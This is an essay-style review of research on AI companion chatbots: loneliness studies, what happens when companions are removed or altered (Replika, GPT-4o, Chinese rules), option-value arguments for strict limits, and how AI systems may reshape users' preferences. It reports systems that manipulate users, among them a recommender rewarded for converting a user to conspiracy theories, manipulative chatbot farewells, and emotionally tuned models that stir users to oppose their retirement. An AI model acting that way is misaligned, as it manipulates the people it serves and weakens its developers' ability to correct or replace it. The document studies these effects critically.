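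Confounding is a problem for *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), which Yutong Zhang and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. An earlier version, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated their chats. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship, and people who did so had lower well-being. Their small networks could explain both the companionship use and the lower well-being.

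Selection can also make chatbots look good. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for companionship were less lonely, especially if they had little human contact, though the more emotionally dependent users were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among lonely people. Chatbots may help people who have few alternatives, or the older people who try new technology may be more active than their peers.

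Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers check which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Using a single question about emotional isolation, they found that people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. With a broader measure of social connection, they found that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn advise against strong conclusions because their analysis was exploratory. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a shorter study with three surveys, found that support from AI predicted less loneliness but more social anxiety.

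Even repeated surveys can't rule out that something else caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness. If Ruth's sister emigrates in March, Ruth may talk to a chatbot more in April and feel lonelier by June, when the loss has sunk in. For *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 439 Character.AI users answered two surveys about a year apart. Their earlier chatbot use had no significant direct link to their later well-being, only an indirect one through their use at the time of the second survey. Heavier users at that point also saw less of other people, but the researchers measured current use, company and well-being at the same time, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they had less company.

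### What happened after the last conversation

Kirk and colleagues last measured the month-long group in the final session and report no later follow-up. Fang and colleagues measured their final outcomes in week four, and Ibrahim and colleagues at the end of week three. The French trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, describes two surveys four weeks apart, the second when the conversations end.

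So nobody knows whether the 5.8-point difference in intentions lasted. If it faded as fast as the phone habit did in the 2020 payment experiment, less than 1 point would remain after three months. It could also grow if people acted on their intentions and found a companion of their own. Kirk and colleagues did ask the people who had a single session with their chatbot about their intentions a month later, and the dose made no significant difference. But the researchers hadn't asked them right after the session, so there may never have been an effect to fade.

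Leaving was fairly common among people who had chosen a companion themselves. Of the 439 people in Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using Character.AI. The true share may be higher or lower, because 743 people from the first survey didn't answer the second. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it. Those who left may have cared least about their chatbots, so their leaving is weak evidence about how hard it would be for the others.

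## What happens when a chatbot is taken away or altered

Zhang and colleagues' survey included people who had chosen to leave Character.AI. The researchers recorded their chatbot use as zero and otherwise analysed them with everyone else, so the results don't show how those who left fared. Finding out what removal does requires taking chatbots away from people chosen at random, which a team did in 2026 with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. For companion chatbots, the evidence comes from cases where companies removed or changed them for their own reasons.

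### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 Americans between May and July 2026. Participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to stop using AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Of the people in the fourteen-day group who finished the study, 81% complied fully.

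Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. People who stopped for fourteen days also felt more supported by others (0.10) and met people in person more often (0.18). In daily surveys they reported more social interactions, and this difference grew over the two weeks. They worked about as much as the control group.

Some participants' answers suggest why giving up a work tool might make people less lonely. About 8% of the fourteen-day group wrote that they had asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as getting a recipe from a relative. Such requests may lead to longer conversations. About 9% credited more free time or fewer distractions. However, 42% of the group noticed little or no change in their social lives, about as many as reported an improvement.

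The effect on loneliness is small and uncertain. Zhao and colleagues planned the study to detect effects of 0.3 or more, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. Participants also knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to feel better connected. The result is more believable because people who were asked to have personal conversations with AI in the large French trial became lonelier.

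Neither emotional state nor a broader measure of well-being changed. If ordinary users depended on ChatGPT the way smokers depend on cigarettes, two weeks without it should have made them feel worse. But the study left out anyone who wouldn't stop for $40 a week, probably including the most dependent people. It also provides little evidence about companion chatbots, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

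### What lasted after access returned

Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 participants answered another survey. Those who had stopped for fourteen days were 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group. The earlier estimate was 0.10, but this doesn't show that the benefit grew, because the implied confidence interval for the later reduction runs from about 0.03 to 0.30 and the two estimates come from different statistical models.

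Dropouts are a bigger concern. About 76% of the fourteen-day group answered the follow-up, compared with 66% of the control group, who had earned much less. If the people missing from the fourteen-day group were typical of it, the missing third of the control group would have to be nearly half a standard deviation less lonely than the rest, after adjusting for initial loneliness, for dropouts to explain the whole effect. That gap is large, so dropouts probably don't explain all of the effect, though they could explain part of it.

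It is unclear whether people kept using AI less. The fourteen-day group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the control group, but there was no significant difference among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, the reduction was similarly larger in people's own estimates than when measured on their phones.

The records are too imprecise to show that use returned to normal. For time spent, the published figures imply an interval from a fall of about 1.0 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.8, which easily includes the reduction people reported. The message counts are more precise but still compatible with a fall of up to 0.42.

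So it is also unclear what kept loneliness down. People may have used AI less or kept up the contacts they had renewed during the break. The follow-up covered well-being and AI use but not socializing. If Ruth and her sister kept talking every week after ChatGPT came back, a short break would have had a lasting effect without changing how much Ruth wanted to use it.

People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but heavier daily users did not benefit more than lighter ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. If so, effects that had built up over years began to ease within two weeks, which is fairly good news about reversibility. But early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, and the study relied on people's own estimates of their daily use.

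A trial that gave people a companion also suggests that habits don't always last. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, some participants talked to Replika daily for three weeks. Of the 65 who answered a survey four weeks after the trial, 14 had used it again and only six were still using it. Of the 65 people who had played word games instead, 40 had played again. Researchers chose the companion for these participants, so the result may not apply to someone who sought one out and has talked to it for two years.

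### Replika turns cold

Many Replika users regarded their companion as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic roleplay for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered advances with "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the earlier version.

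*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Reddit communities about Replika, written in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141. There was no comparable rise in the same period of 2022, or after a different Replika update that June. Posts containing phrases linked to poor mental health, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad, and 40 of them expressed sadness about losing the companion altogether.

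*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, reports that the negativity persisted for close to a month. The researchers' data ended on 28 February, 25 days after the update, when posts were still more negative than before it, so the figure doesn't measure how long people took to recover. The company didn't restore the old companions until March, so the data also can't show whether getting a companion back ended the distress.

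A later version of the research, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, added OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles (2026) describes the results in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues*. The study covered 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

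These numbers describe posts, and the share of users in distress could be much lower. Daily posts about Replika quadrupled after the update, presumably because upset people had more to say than contented ones. No clinician assessed the people posting. Some distress may also be missing from the posts. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues that people who grieve for a machine expect others to judge them, so they may hide their grief.

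### What people did next

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of removing it in August 2025, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026, written by only 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked around the final retirement and then declined gradually, but had not stopped by the end of March. The posts show how long the campaign lasted, which may differ from how long people grieved, since activists can keep posting out of anger after their sadness has passed.

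Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. People may have looked for alternatives without posting about it, but many didn't regard the newer models as replacements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes that the newer models were actually colder. According to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into later models, but four people with AI companions told Semafor that some users were mourning.

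When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarizes research by Jaime Banks, who found that users did this when they saw the companion as something they could move, while those who thought it existed only in the app grieved as if it had died.

Many more people faced this choice in July 2026, when several Chinese companies removed user-created companions as new national rules on humanlike AI took effect. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 89 discussions on the social network RedNote. Some users kept their old accounts in case the companion came back. Others copied its personality and their chat history to another service, or rebuilt it on their own computers. These records often weren't enough to recreate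 the companion, and one user felt that it had become someone different after the move. Some users gave up on companions or on the company that had removed theirs.

*我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer"; 姜, 2026) profiles a woman who chose not to move her companion. She runs a hotpot restaurant and used to message him when she finished work at about one in the morning. A month after losing him, she was still so distracted that she cut her hand chopping vegetables, and at night she reread their old conversations until she fell asleep. She had never told anyone about him. In September, Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reported that some users still felt an "emotional void". These accounts show that distress can last for at least several weeks, but not how common this is.

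How a relationship with a chatbot ends may affect how people cope. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed posts about such endings from five Reddit communities. People who thought they could undo a change got stuck trying to fix their companion. People who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, though this may just be because people leave when they are ready to. Leaving by choice can still hurt. One married man deleted his companion because he was thinking about her constantly, and wrote that he felt empty and broken afterwards.

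Teenagers also lost companions when Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' posts, describes one in which a teenager said the app had helped them manage their mental health and they could no longer use it. Nobody has measured whether teenagers take longer than adults to recover.

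### Dependence, attachment or a consumer complaint

Distress at losing a chatbot could resemble what people feel when they stop smoking, when a close friend moves abroad or when a company ruins a product they have paid for. In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) distinguish grief from dependency and from addiction-like use, and note that distress may be an expected response to losing a service and a matter of consumer protection.

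Part of the distress is a consumer complaint. After Replika's update, 321 posts mentioned refunds, about five times the number that contained the mental health phrases. In Wu's collection, 29% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o appealed to users' rights. Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest and found that people were angry about losing the choice of model as well as the model itself. This kind of distress should ease if companies give notice, offer refunds or let people keep the old version.

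But people also seem to lose something that a refund wouldn't replace. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things and rate their reactions from 0 to 100. The users expected to be as disappointed to lose their favourite app as their Replika, at about 75 for each. They expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than any other technology, but less than a pet (75). These are predictions by enthusiasts whom the researchers recruited with help from Replika's chief executive. Still, the 2025 and 2026 protests fit the same pattern. Among the posts Wu found that gave a reason, the most common kind, at 37%, mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship.

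Attachment isn't necessarily harmful. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that it can give people a sense of security, but that it also leaves them open to being hurt by a company's decisions. The woman with the restaurant may have been better off for having a companion to message at one in the morning, even though she suffered when it disappeared. Before calling her attachment a harmful dependence, we would want evidence that the companion was making her life worse or that she had been trying to use it less.

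Semafor describes a woman who considers herself married to a companion based on ChatGPT and was working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) reports that some teenagers who tried to quit Character.AI felt sad, anxious or incomplete without it. Neither source shows how many of the people who grieved had been using their chatbots compulsively. Distress at loss is therefore a poor measure of harmful dependence, and counting everyone who grieves would probably overestimate it.

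People's accounts of their own motives aren't reliable evidence either. Many of the Chinese users told journalists that they weren't emotionally dependent and were defending their digital property. But the new rules forbid companies from inducing emotional dependence, so admitting to it would have helped the case against their companions. GPT-4o's users had an incentive to emphasize their attachment, since OpenAI had already restored the model once after people wrote about their grief.

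The mourning is better evidence that people's preferences changed. Some people refuse a similar chatbot, or feel that a copy with the same memories is somebody else. Learning that chatbots listen well doesn't explain this. They want one particular companion, and they can't have wanted it before they met it. Friendships often change people's preferences in this way, though it is unusual for a company to own the friend.

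This kind of change is hard to undo, at least at first, and that difficulty can also deter companies from trying. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 is an example, though the protest only delayed the model's retirement, which went ahead six months later. It is unknown whether the attachment itself fades over the following year.

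### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have taken companion chatbots away from randomly chosen heavy users and followed those users for months. The existing removal experiments involve people who use AI mainly as a tool. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a study in which 11 South Korean workers went four days without AI, excluded emotional dependence by design.

In the missing experiment, researchers might recruit a thousand people who talk to a companion for at least an hour a day, and pay a random half to stop for two months. They would measure distress every week, keep records of actual use, and ask both groups about their loneliness, friendships and preferences for another year. The possible explanations predict different results:

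- If the companions had been doing harm, people who stopped should feel worse at first, then better than those who carried on.
- If people were attached to companions that did them little harm or good, the distress should fade and the two groups should end up about equally well off.
- If much of the distress was a consumer complaint, people who got notice and could keep their chat history should be far less upset than people who lost everything overnight. Testing this would take a further random division of the people who stop.

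Such an experiment would share some problems with the social media ones. The most attached people would refuse to take part, so researchers should at least record how many refuse at each payment offered. Deleting someone's companion for a study would also be wrong. Researchers could store it and return it later, but waiting for a companion to come back may feel very different from losing it for good.

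A company that has already decided to retire a companion could avoid the last problem by removing it from randomly chosen groups of users a few months apart. Those who still had it would serve as the control group. The Chinese rules came out three months before they took effect, which would have been long enough to survey users beforehand.

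## When a hard-to-reverse change justifies a strict limit

Nobody has run that experiment, so companies and governments have to decide how much AI may influence people's preferences without knowing how long the changes last. One option is a strict limit, which forbids a kind of influence or design outright instead of weighing each case. The main argument for imposing one before the evidence is available comes from environmental economics.

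Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a government that must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it. If the government keeps the forest, it can still allow logging next year, when it may know more about what the forest is worth, but it can't undo logging. Keeping the forest is therefore worth more than a simple forecast of costs and benefits suggests. Economists call the extra amount option value or quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Henry (1974) made a similar argument in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

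Applied to feeds and chatbots, the argument goes like this:

1. A system that influences what people want may harm them, and nobody yet knows whether it will.
2. If it does, removing the system won't undo the change, or will undo it only slowly or at high cost.
3. Waiting will show whether the influence is harmful.
4. The government can lift a ban later, and people will have lost little by the delay.
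5. When people expect to learn more, keeping a choice open has a value of its own.
6. Here, that value is greater than what people give up while they wait.
7. So the government should forbid the influence until it knows more.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry support the fifth premise. The other premises depend on facts about feeds and chatbots, and a reader could reject any of these premises. The argument supports only a temporary ban, so a permanent one would need further argument.

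### A worked example

Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow a new kind of companion chatbot. If it does, people gain 4 units of well-being now. There is a 70% chance that the chatbot is benign, in which case they gain another 10 later. There is a 30% chance that it changes them for the worse. If so, they lose 30 later, unless the change can be undone, in which case they neither gain nor lose. Call the probability that a harmful change is not undone *r*. Allowing the chatbot is then worth

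4 + (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 30 × *r*) = 11 − 9*r*

If the government waits, people gain nothing now. Later it learns which kind of chatbot this is and allows only a benign one, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting is better if 11 − 9*r* is less than 7, which means *r* is above 4/9, or about 0.44.

If harmful changes are always permanent, allowing the chatbot now is worth 2 and never allowing it is worth 0, so a government that thought it had to choose now or never would allow it. But waiting is worth 7 because it has option value, meaning the government can avoid the harm and still get the later benefit.

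The answer depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if *r* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| People gain 2 now instead of 4 | 0.22 |
| People gain 8 now | 0.89 |
| The chance of harm is 10% instead of 30% | Never better |
| The chance of harm is 50% | 0.27 |
| The lasting harm is 10 instead of 30 | Never better |
| The lasting harm is 60 | 0.22 |
| A benign chatbot brings 20 later instead of 10 | 0.44 |
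| Undoing a harmful change costs 10 | 0.17 |
| Delay shrinks the later benefit from 10 to 6 | 0.76 |
| Waiting has only a 50% chance of revealing the truth, and otherwise the ban stays | 0.83 |

The case for a delay depends on how the benefit people give up now compares with the expected lasting harm. The size of the later benefit does not affect this comparison, because people get that benefit whether or not they wait. A company therefore cannot argue against a delay by pointing to its product's future benefits, unless the delay would reduce them.

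The row about the harm involved in undoing a change matters because reversibility is usually a matter of degree. Someone may get over a companion chatbot, for example, but only after six miserable months. If recovery does a third as much harm as a permanent change, waiting is better unless at least five in six harmful changes can be undone.

The right value of *r* also depends on the kind of change. The phone habit measured in 2020 apparently lost half its strength in about a month, which suggests a low *r*. Switching off X's algorithm did not move opinions back within seven weeks, which suggests a higher *r*, at least while people keep the same follow lists.

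Lowering *r* may be better than banning anything. If *r* is 0.6, allowing the chatbot is worth 5.6, which is less than waiting is worth, so the government should wait. If companies could reduce *r* to 0.3, for example by making it easier to leave a companion gradually, allowing the chatbot would be worth 8.3. That would be better than waiting as long as the measure costs less than 1.3.

### When people can learn only from exposure

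Banning companion chatbots would make it much harder to learn what five years of using one does to people, whereas botanists can still study a forest that is preserved. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning conditional on preservation. If nobody learns anything during a ban, the ban has no quasi-option value, and this argument for it fails. In the example, an uninformative ban is worth 0, while allowing the chatbot is worth at least 2.

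A small trial avoids this choice. Suppose the government lets 1% of people use the chatbot, learns from them whether it is harmful, and then decides for everyone else. Even if every harmful change is permanent, the average person gets

(0.01 × 2) + (0.99 × 7) = 6.95

This is nearly as good as learning the truth without exposing anyone. Hanemann (1989) notes in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about option value change when a decision-maker can develop part of an area instead of all or none of it. A trial is a partial development of this kind.

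This sum leaves out some drawbacks of trials. Participants bear the risk for everyone else, so they have to be volunteers who know what might happen to them. A one-year trial can't reveal harm that takes five years to appear. A trial of scattered individuals would also miss effects that depend on everyone using a product, such as the fear of missing out that keeps students on TikTok. To measure those effects, researchers would have to give or withhold the product across whole schools or towns.

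Releasing a product to everyone at once can also keep researchers from learning its effects, because it leaves nobody to compare users with. Researchers can no longer find many adults who have never used a feed, though they can still find many who don't use a companion chatbot. A slow release has some value just because it preserves a comparison group for a while.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had recognized, but not in all. It may not, for example, when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

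### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties contain a less exact version of the argument, called the precautionary principle. In its strong form, it forbids anything that might be dangerous until someone shows it is safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejects this form because it "leads in no direction at all". Every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so the principle forbids them all. He cites the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not proceed when their possible harms "are not fully understood". By that standard, a government could neither allow companion chatbots nor take them away from people who rely on them.

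The weaker form appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which tells governments not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers such versions sensible, but they leave open how much a government should give up to avoid an uncertain harm. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), Sunstein uses option value to answer this. He proposes giving up something now, a premium, to avoid irreversible harm, with the size of the premium depending on the details. In the worked example, the premium is the 4 units that people give up now.

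Sunstein also warns that "irreversible" can apply to too much. Time runs in one direction, so every loss is irreversible in a sense. Ruth won't get back the evenings she spent on videos, even if her habit disappears tomorrow. And a permanent loss can be trivial, like losing a wisdom tooth. The word is useful only for changes that are both lasting and serious.

People sometimes use "irreversible" to mean that what they have lost was unique. Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) separates this idea from option value. Nobody thinks that enough money would replace an extinct species of tiger, and someone might feel the same about a teenager's first friendships, or about the person Ruth was when she read every evening. This idea could support a permanent limit, but it isn't enough to determine where to set one. Sunstein thinks it calls for a certain way of thinking about the loss, not for any particular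 policy.

Sunstein's most damaging point against the argument is that both acting and not acting may cause irreversible losses. Cutting carbon emissions requires investments that nobody can get back, so some economists have concluded that uncertainty about the climate is a reason to invest less for now. Sunstein disagrees with them about the climate, but accepts that the losses on each side have to be compared. A ban on companion chatbots could also do lasting harm. A widower might spend his last two years lonelier than he needed to be, or a small company with a carefully designed product might close permanently.

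The government might also keep the ban after it is no longer needed. If there is a 40% chance that the government never lifts it, even after the chatbot turns out to be benign, waiting is worth 4.2 instead of 7. Waiting is then better only if *r* is above 0.76. The fourth premise, that people can easily reverse the restriction, therefore needs as much scrutiny as the claim that they can't reverse the harm.

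### Whose preferences count after the change

In the example, somebody has to judge that the loss is 30. When loggers clear a forest, the people who judge the loss still care about forests. But if three years of videos leave Ruth content and with no interest in novels, the feed has changed the standards she uses to judge the loss.

In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Since the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him seems to do him no harm. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, and asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a good policy if the process that limits their choices also shapes their wants. He writes in the preface that if preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy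 them. Every policy would then pass the test, so it couldn't help us choose between them.

Ruth's case differs from the fox's because her novels are still on the shelf. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming hasn't deceived herself. So we can't tell whether a person's preferences are good or bad just from knowing that something outside her shaped them or that she approves of them.

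Governments face the same problem when they nudge people, that is, influence their choices without removing any options. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves" after the nudge. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that this test gives no clear answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy whichever option they chose.

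Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives the example of a government that nudges a contentedly childless person into adopting. Once he loves the child, he is glad of the nudge, so it passes. An obvious repair is to ask him before as well as after, but Pettigrew shows that this can fail too. He attaches numbers to how much a person values each life:

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
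|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so his answers would support the nudge both times. Yet adopting takes him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12. Similarly, someone might want a companion chatbot before trying one and still want it a year later, but value his life as a whole less by then. It is still useful to ask people before and after whether they want the product, but researchers should also ask them how good their lives are.

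Pettigrew's solution in *Choosing for Changing Selves* is to treat a person as a series of selves and take a weighted average of their values. If the present self counts three times as much as the future one, the happy parent's average for adopting is (0.75 × 8) + (0.25 × 128) = 38. This is more than 12, so the nudge is legitimate. The unhappy parent's average is 99, which is less than 120, so the nudge isn't legitimate for them.

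The method gives a sensible answer for the unhappy parent, but a company could exploit it. For the happy parent, adopting has the higher average value as soon as the future self gets more than 1/30 of the weight, because that self values parenthood so highly. A chatbot could likewise pass by making people value it intensely enough. Pettigrew lets people give little weight to a future self they don't recognize, and none to one whose values they find abhorrent. But he admits that these weights are hard to discover and that people often haven't settled on any.

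According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul has a different objection, that Pettigrew's method wrongly treats our future selves like other people. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned beforehand, and also changes their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. If she is right, someone deciding whether to begin a relationship with a chatbot may not know enough to give meaningful consent in advance, just as their approval afterwards may not settle the matter.

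Another problem with feeds and chatbots is that there may be no moment at which to ask. The same entry points out that love often changes people gradually, through steps such as a smile or a coffee that don't transform anyone by themselves. Ruth decided hundreds of times to watch one more video without ever deciding whether to become someone who doesn't read.

### Eight ways to choose for Bob

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what objective a developer could give an AI system when its users' preferences may change. Usually, a reward function *R* gives each action a score. The paper uses a family of functions *R*θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times.

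In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he rates being shown one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates being shown one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him the theories scores worse than leaving him alone over one step and the same over two. Over three or more steps, the system scores highest by converting him.

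Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a serious weakness:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those at the end | Gives the system a free hand to change them |
| Initial | Those at the start | Can lock people in, or leave them miserable later |
| Natural shifts | Those people would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to do better |
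| Myopic | Those now, ignoring the future | Makes systems less capable and can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Relying on someone's initial preferences can also change people. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

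The last two objectives are strict limits. The constrained objective forbids the system from altering how a person's preferences would otherwise develop. ParetoUD allows influence only if the person would rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences she could come to have. It then picks a policy that can't be improved for one set without making it worse for another. Bob's two sets of preferences disagree completely, so under either rule the system has to leave him alone, which seems right in his case. But people use tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change, and a strict rule could stop those systems from doing anything useful.

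The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designer knows exactly how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues point out that this makes the problem look easier than it is, so better data alone won't solve it. Designers have to accept either excessive caution or the risk of misjudging which influences are acceptable. The researchers are still fairly hopeful, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

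### Why compulsive use is easier

People who use social media compulsively often object to their use by their own standards. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media but, once he has logged on, wants to stay for thirty. After he logs off, he again thinks five would have been best, so he prefers the longer session only while he is logged on.

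This person would rather not log on than stay for thirty minutes. If he foresees that he would stay that long, he stays off, which is only his second choice. If he installs an app that logs him off after five minutes, he gets his first choice but has the trouble of setting up the app. Temptation can therefore make people worse off even when they resist it. A feed that let him set a firm stopping point in advance would save him most of the trouble of using a separate app.

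Binding oneself still raises a question about autonomy, since it removes an option the later self would have chosen. But his preference for thirty minutes is much easier to dismiss than Ruth's contentment after three years of videos, because it lasts only while he is logged on and he disowns it as soon as he leaves.

The person has good reason to want a limit even though his preferences revert within half an hour, so the argument from irreversibility isn't needed here. A rule against manipulative farewells from chatbots, for example, can be justified by the fact that people repeatedly say they want to leave. Users would also lose very little from such a rule. If people gained only 0.5 units now from these messages, instead of the 4 in the worked example, a ban would be better whenever *r* was above about 0.06.

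The argument from irreversibility is needed most when people have come to want what the system gives them and don't complain, but the evidence is also weakest in those cases.

### Friends, adults and minorities

Friends, teachers, novels and advertisements also change what people want. A rule against all lasting influence on preferences would forbid most of education, so a reasonable limit has to be narrower. One option is to forbid companies from training systems in ways that reward changing what users want, whether or not the change is good for them. A friend who takes someone to the opera will probably notice if they hate it, and cares whether they do. A system that maximizes viewing time has no such check. It may also push millions of people in the same direction. Advertisers share some of these features, so the difference is one of degree.

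Like the penalty on preference shifts, a limit can block changes that people want, such as a taste for exercise that someone asks a chatbot to help her acquire. An exception for requests that the company didn't prompt would allow these changes. People would still miss some tastes that they would have been delighted to acquire but never thought to ask for, though they would find others through friends, libraries and random recommendations.

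Adults may reasonably resent a government that protects them from their own choices. Pettigrew distinguishes paternalists who help people achieve the ends they already have from those who try to give them better ends. Limits on compulsive design mostly do the first. A ban on affectionate chatbots for adults who want them is closer to the second and needs a stronger justification. A rule is easier to justify if it restricts what companies may train their systems to do rather than what people may use, but it can still remove a product that some adults would have chosen.

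A government that restricts a product to protect people's preferences also influences those preferences. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, note that critics of nudging see a serious obstacle when preferences depend on the nudge itself. After ten years without affectionate chatbots, people might find them distasteful and approve of the ban. Their approval would be no better evidence for the ban than happy users' approval would have been for allowing the chatbots.

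The average effects of feeds and chatbots have mostly been small, but a small average effect can coexist with severe harm to a few users. Suppose that out of 100 users, 97 gain 1 unit each and 3 lose 30 each, for an average gain of 0.07. Someone who simply adds up gains and losses would allow the product, while someone who gives enough extra weight to severe losses would forbid it. Both should prefer a rule that protects the three and leaves the others alone, if the three can be identified. If they can't, the case for a wider limit depends on how easily the 97 could find something nearly as good.

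### A strict limit or a graded penalty

A graded penalty discourages influence without forbidding it. One example is the penalty on preference shifts that Carroll and colleagues tested in their simulated recommender, and another would be a tax on measured harm. The system or company can still exert the influence when the benefit outweighs the penalty.

Suppose a tutoring program changes students in ways that are worth 8 units to them and its maker but do 2 units of lasting harm. If the penalty equals the harm, the company pays 2 and goes ahead, for a net benefit of 6. A ban would lose that benefit. Now suppose an affectionate chatbot is also worth 8 but does 20 units of lasting harm. A penalty of 20 would stop it. But if regulators can detect only 30% of the harm, the penalty is 6, the company goes ahead, and the net loss is 12.

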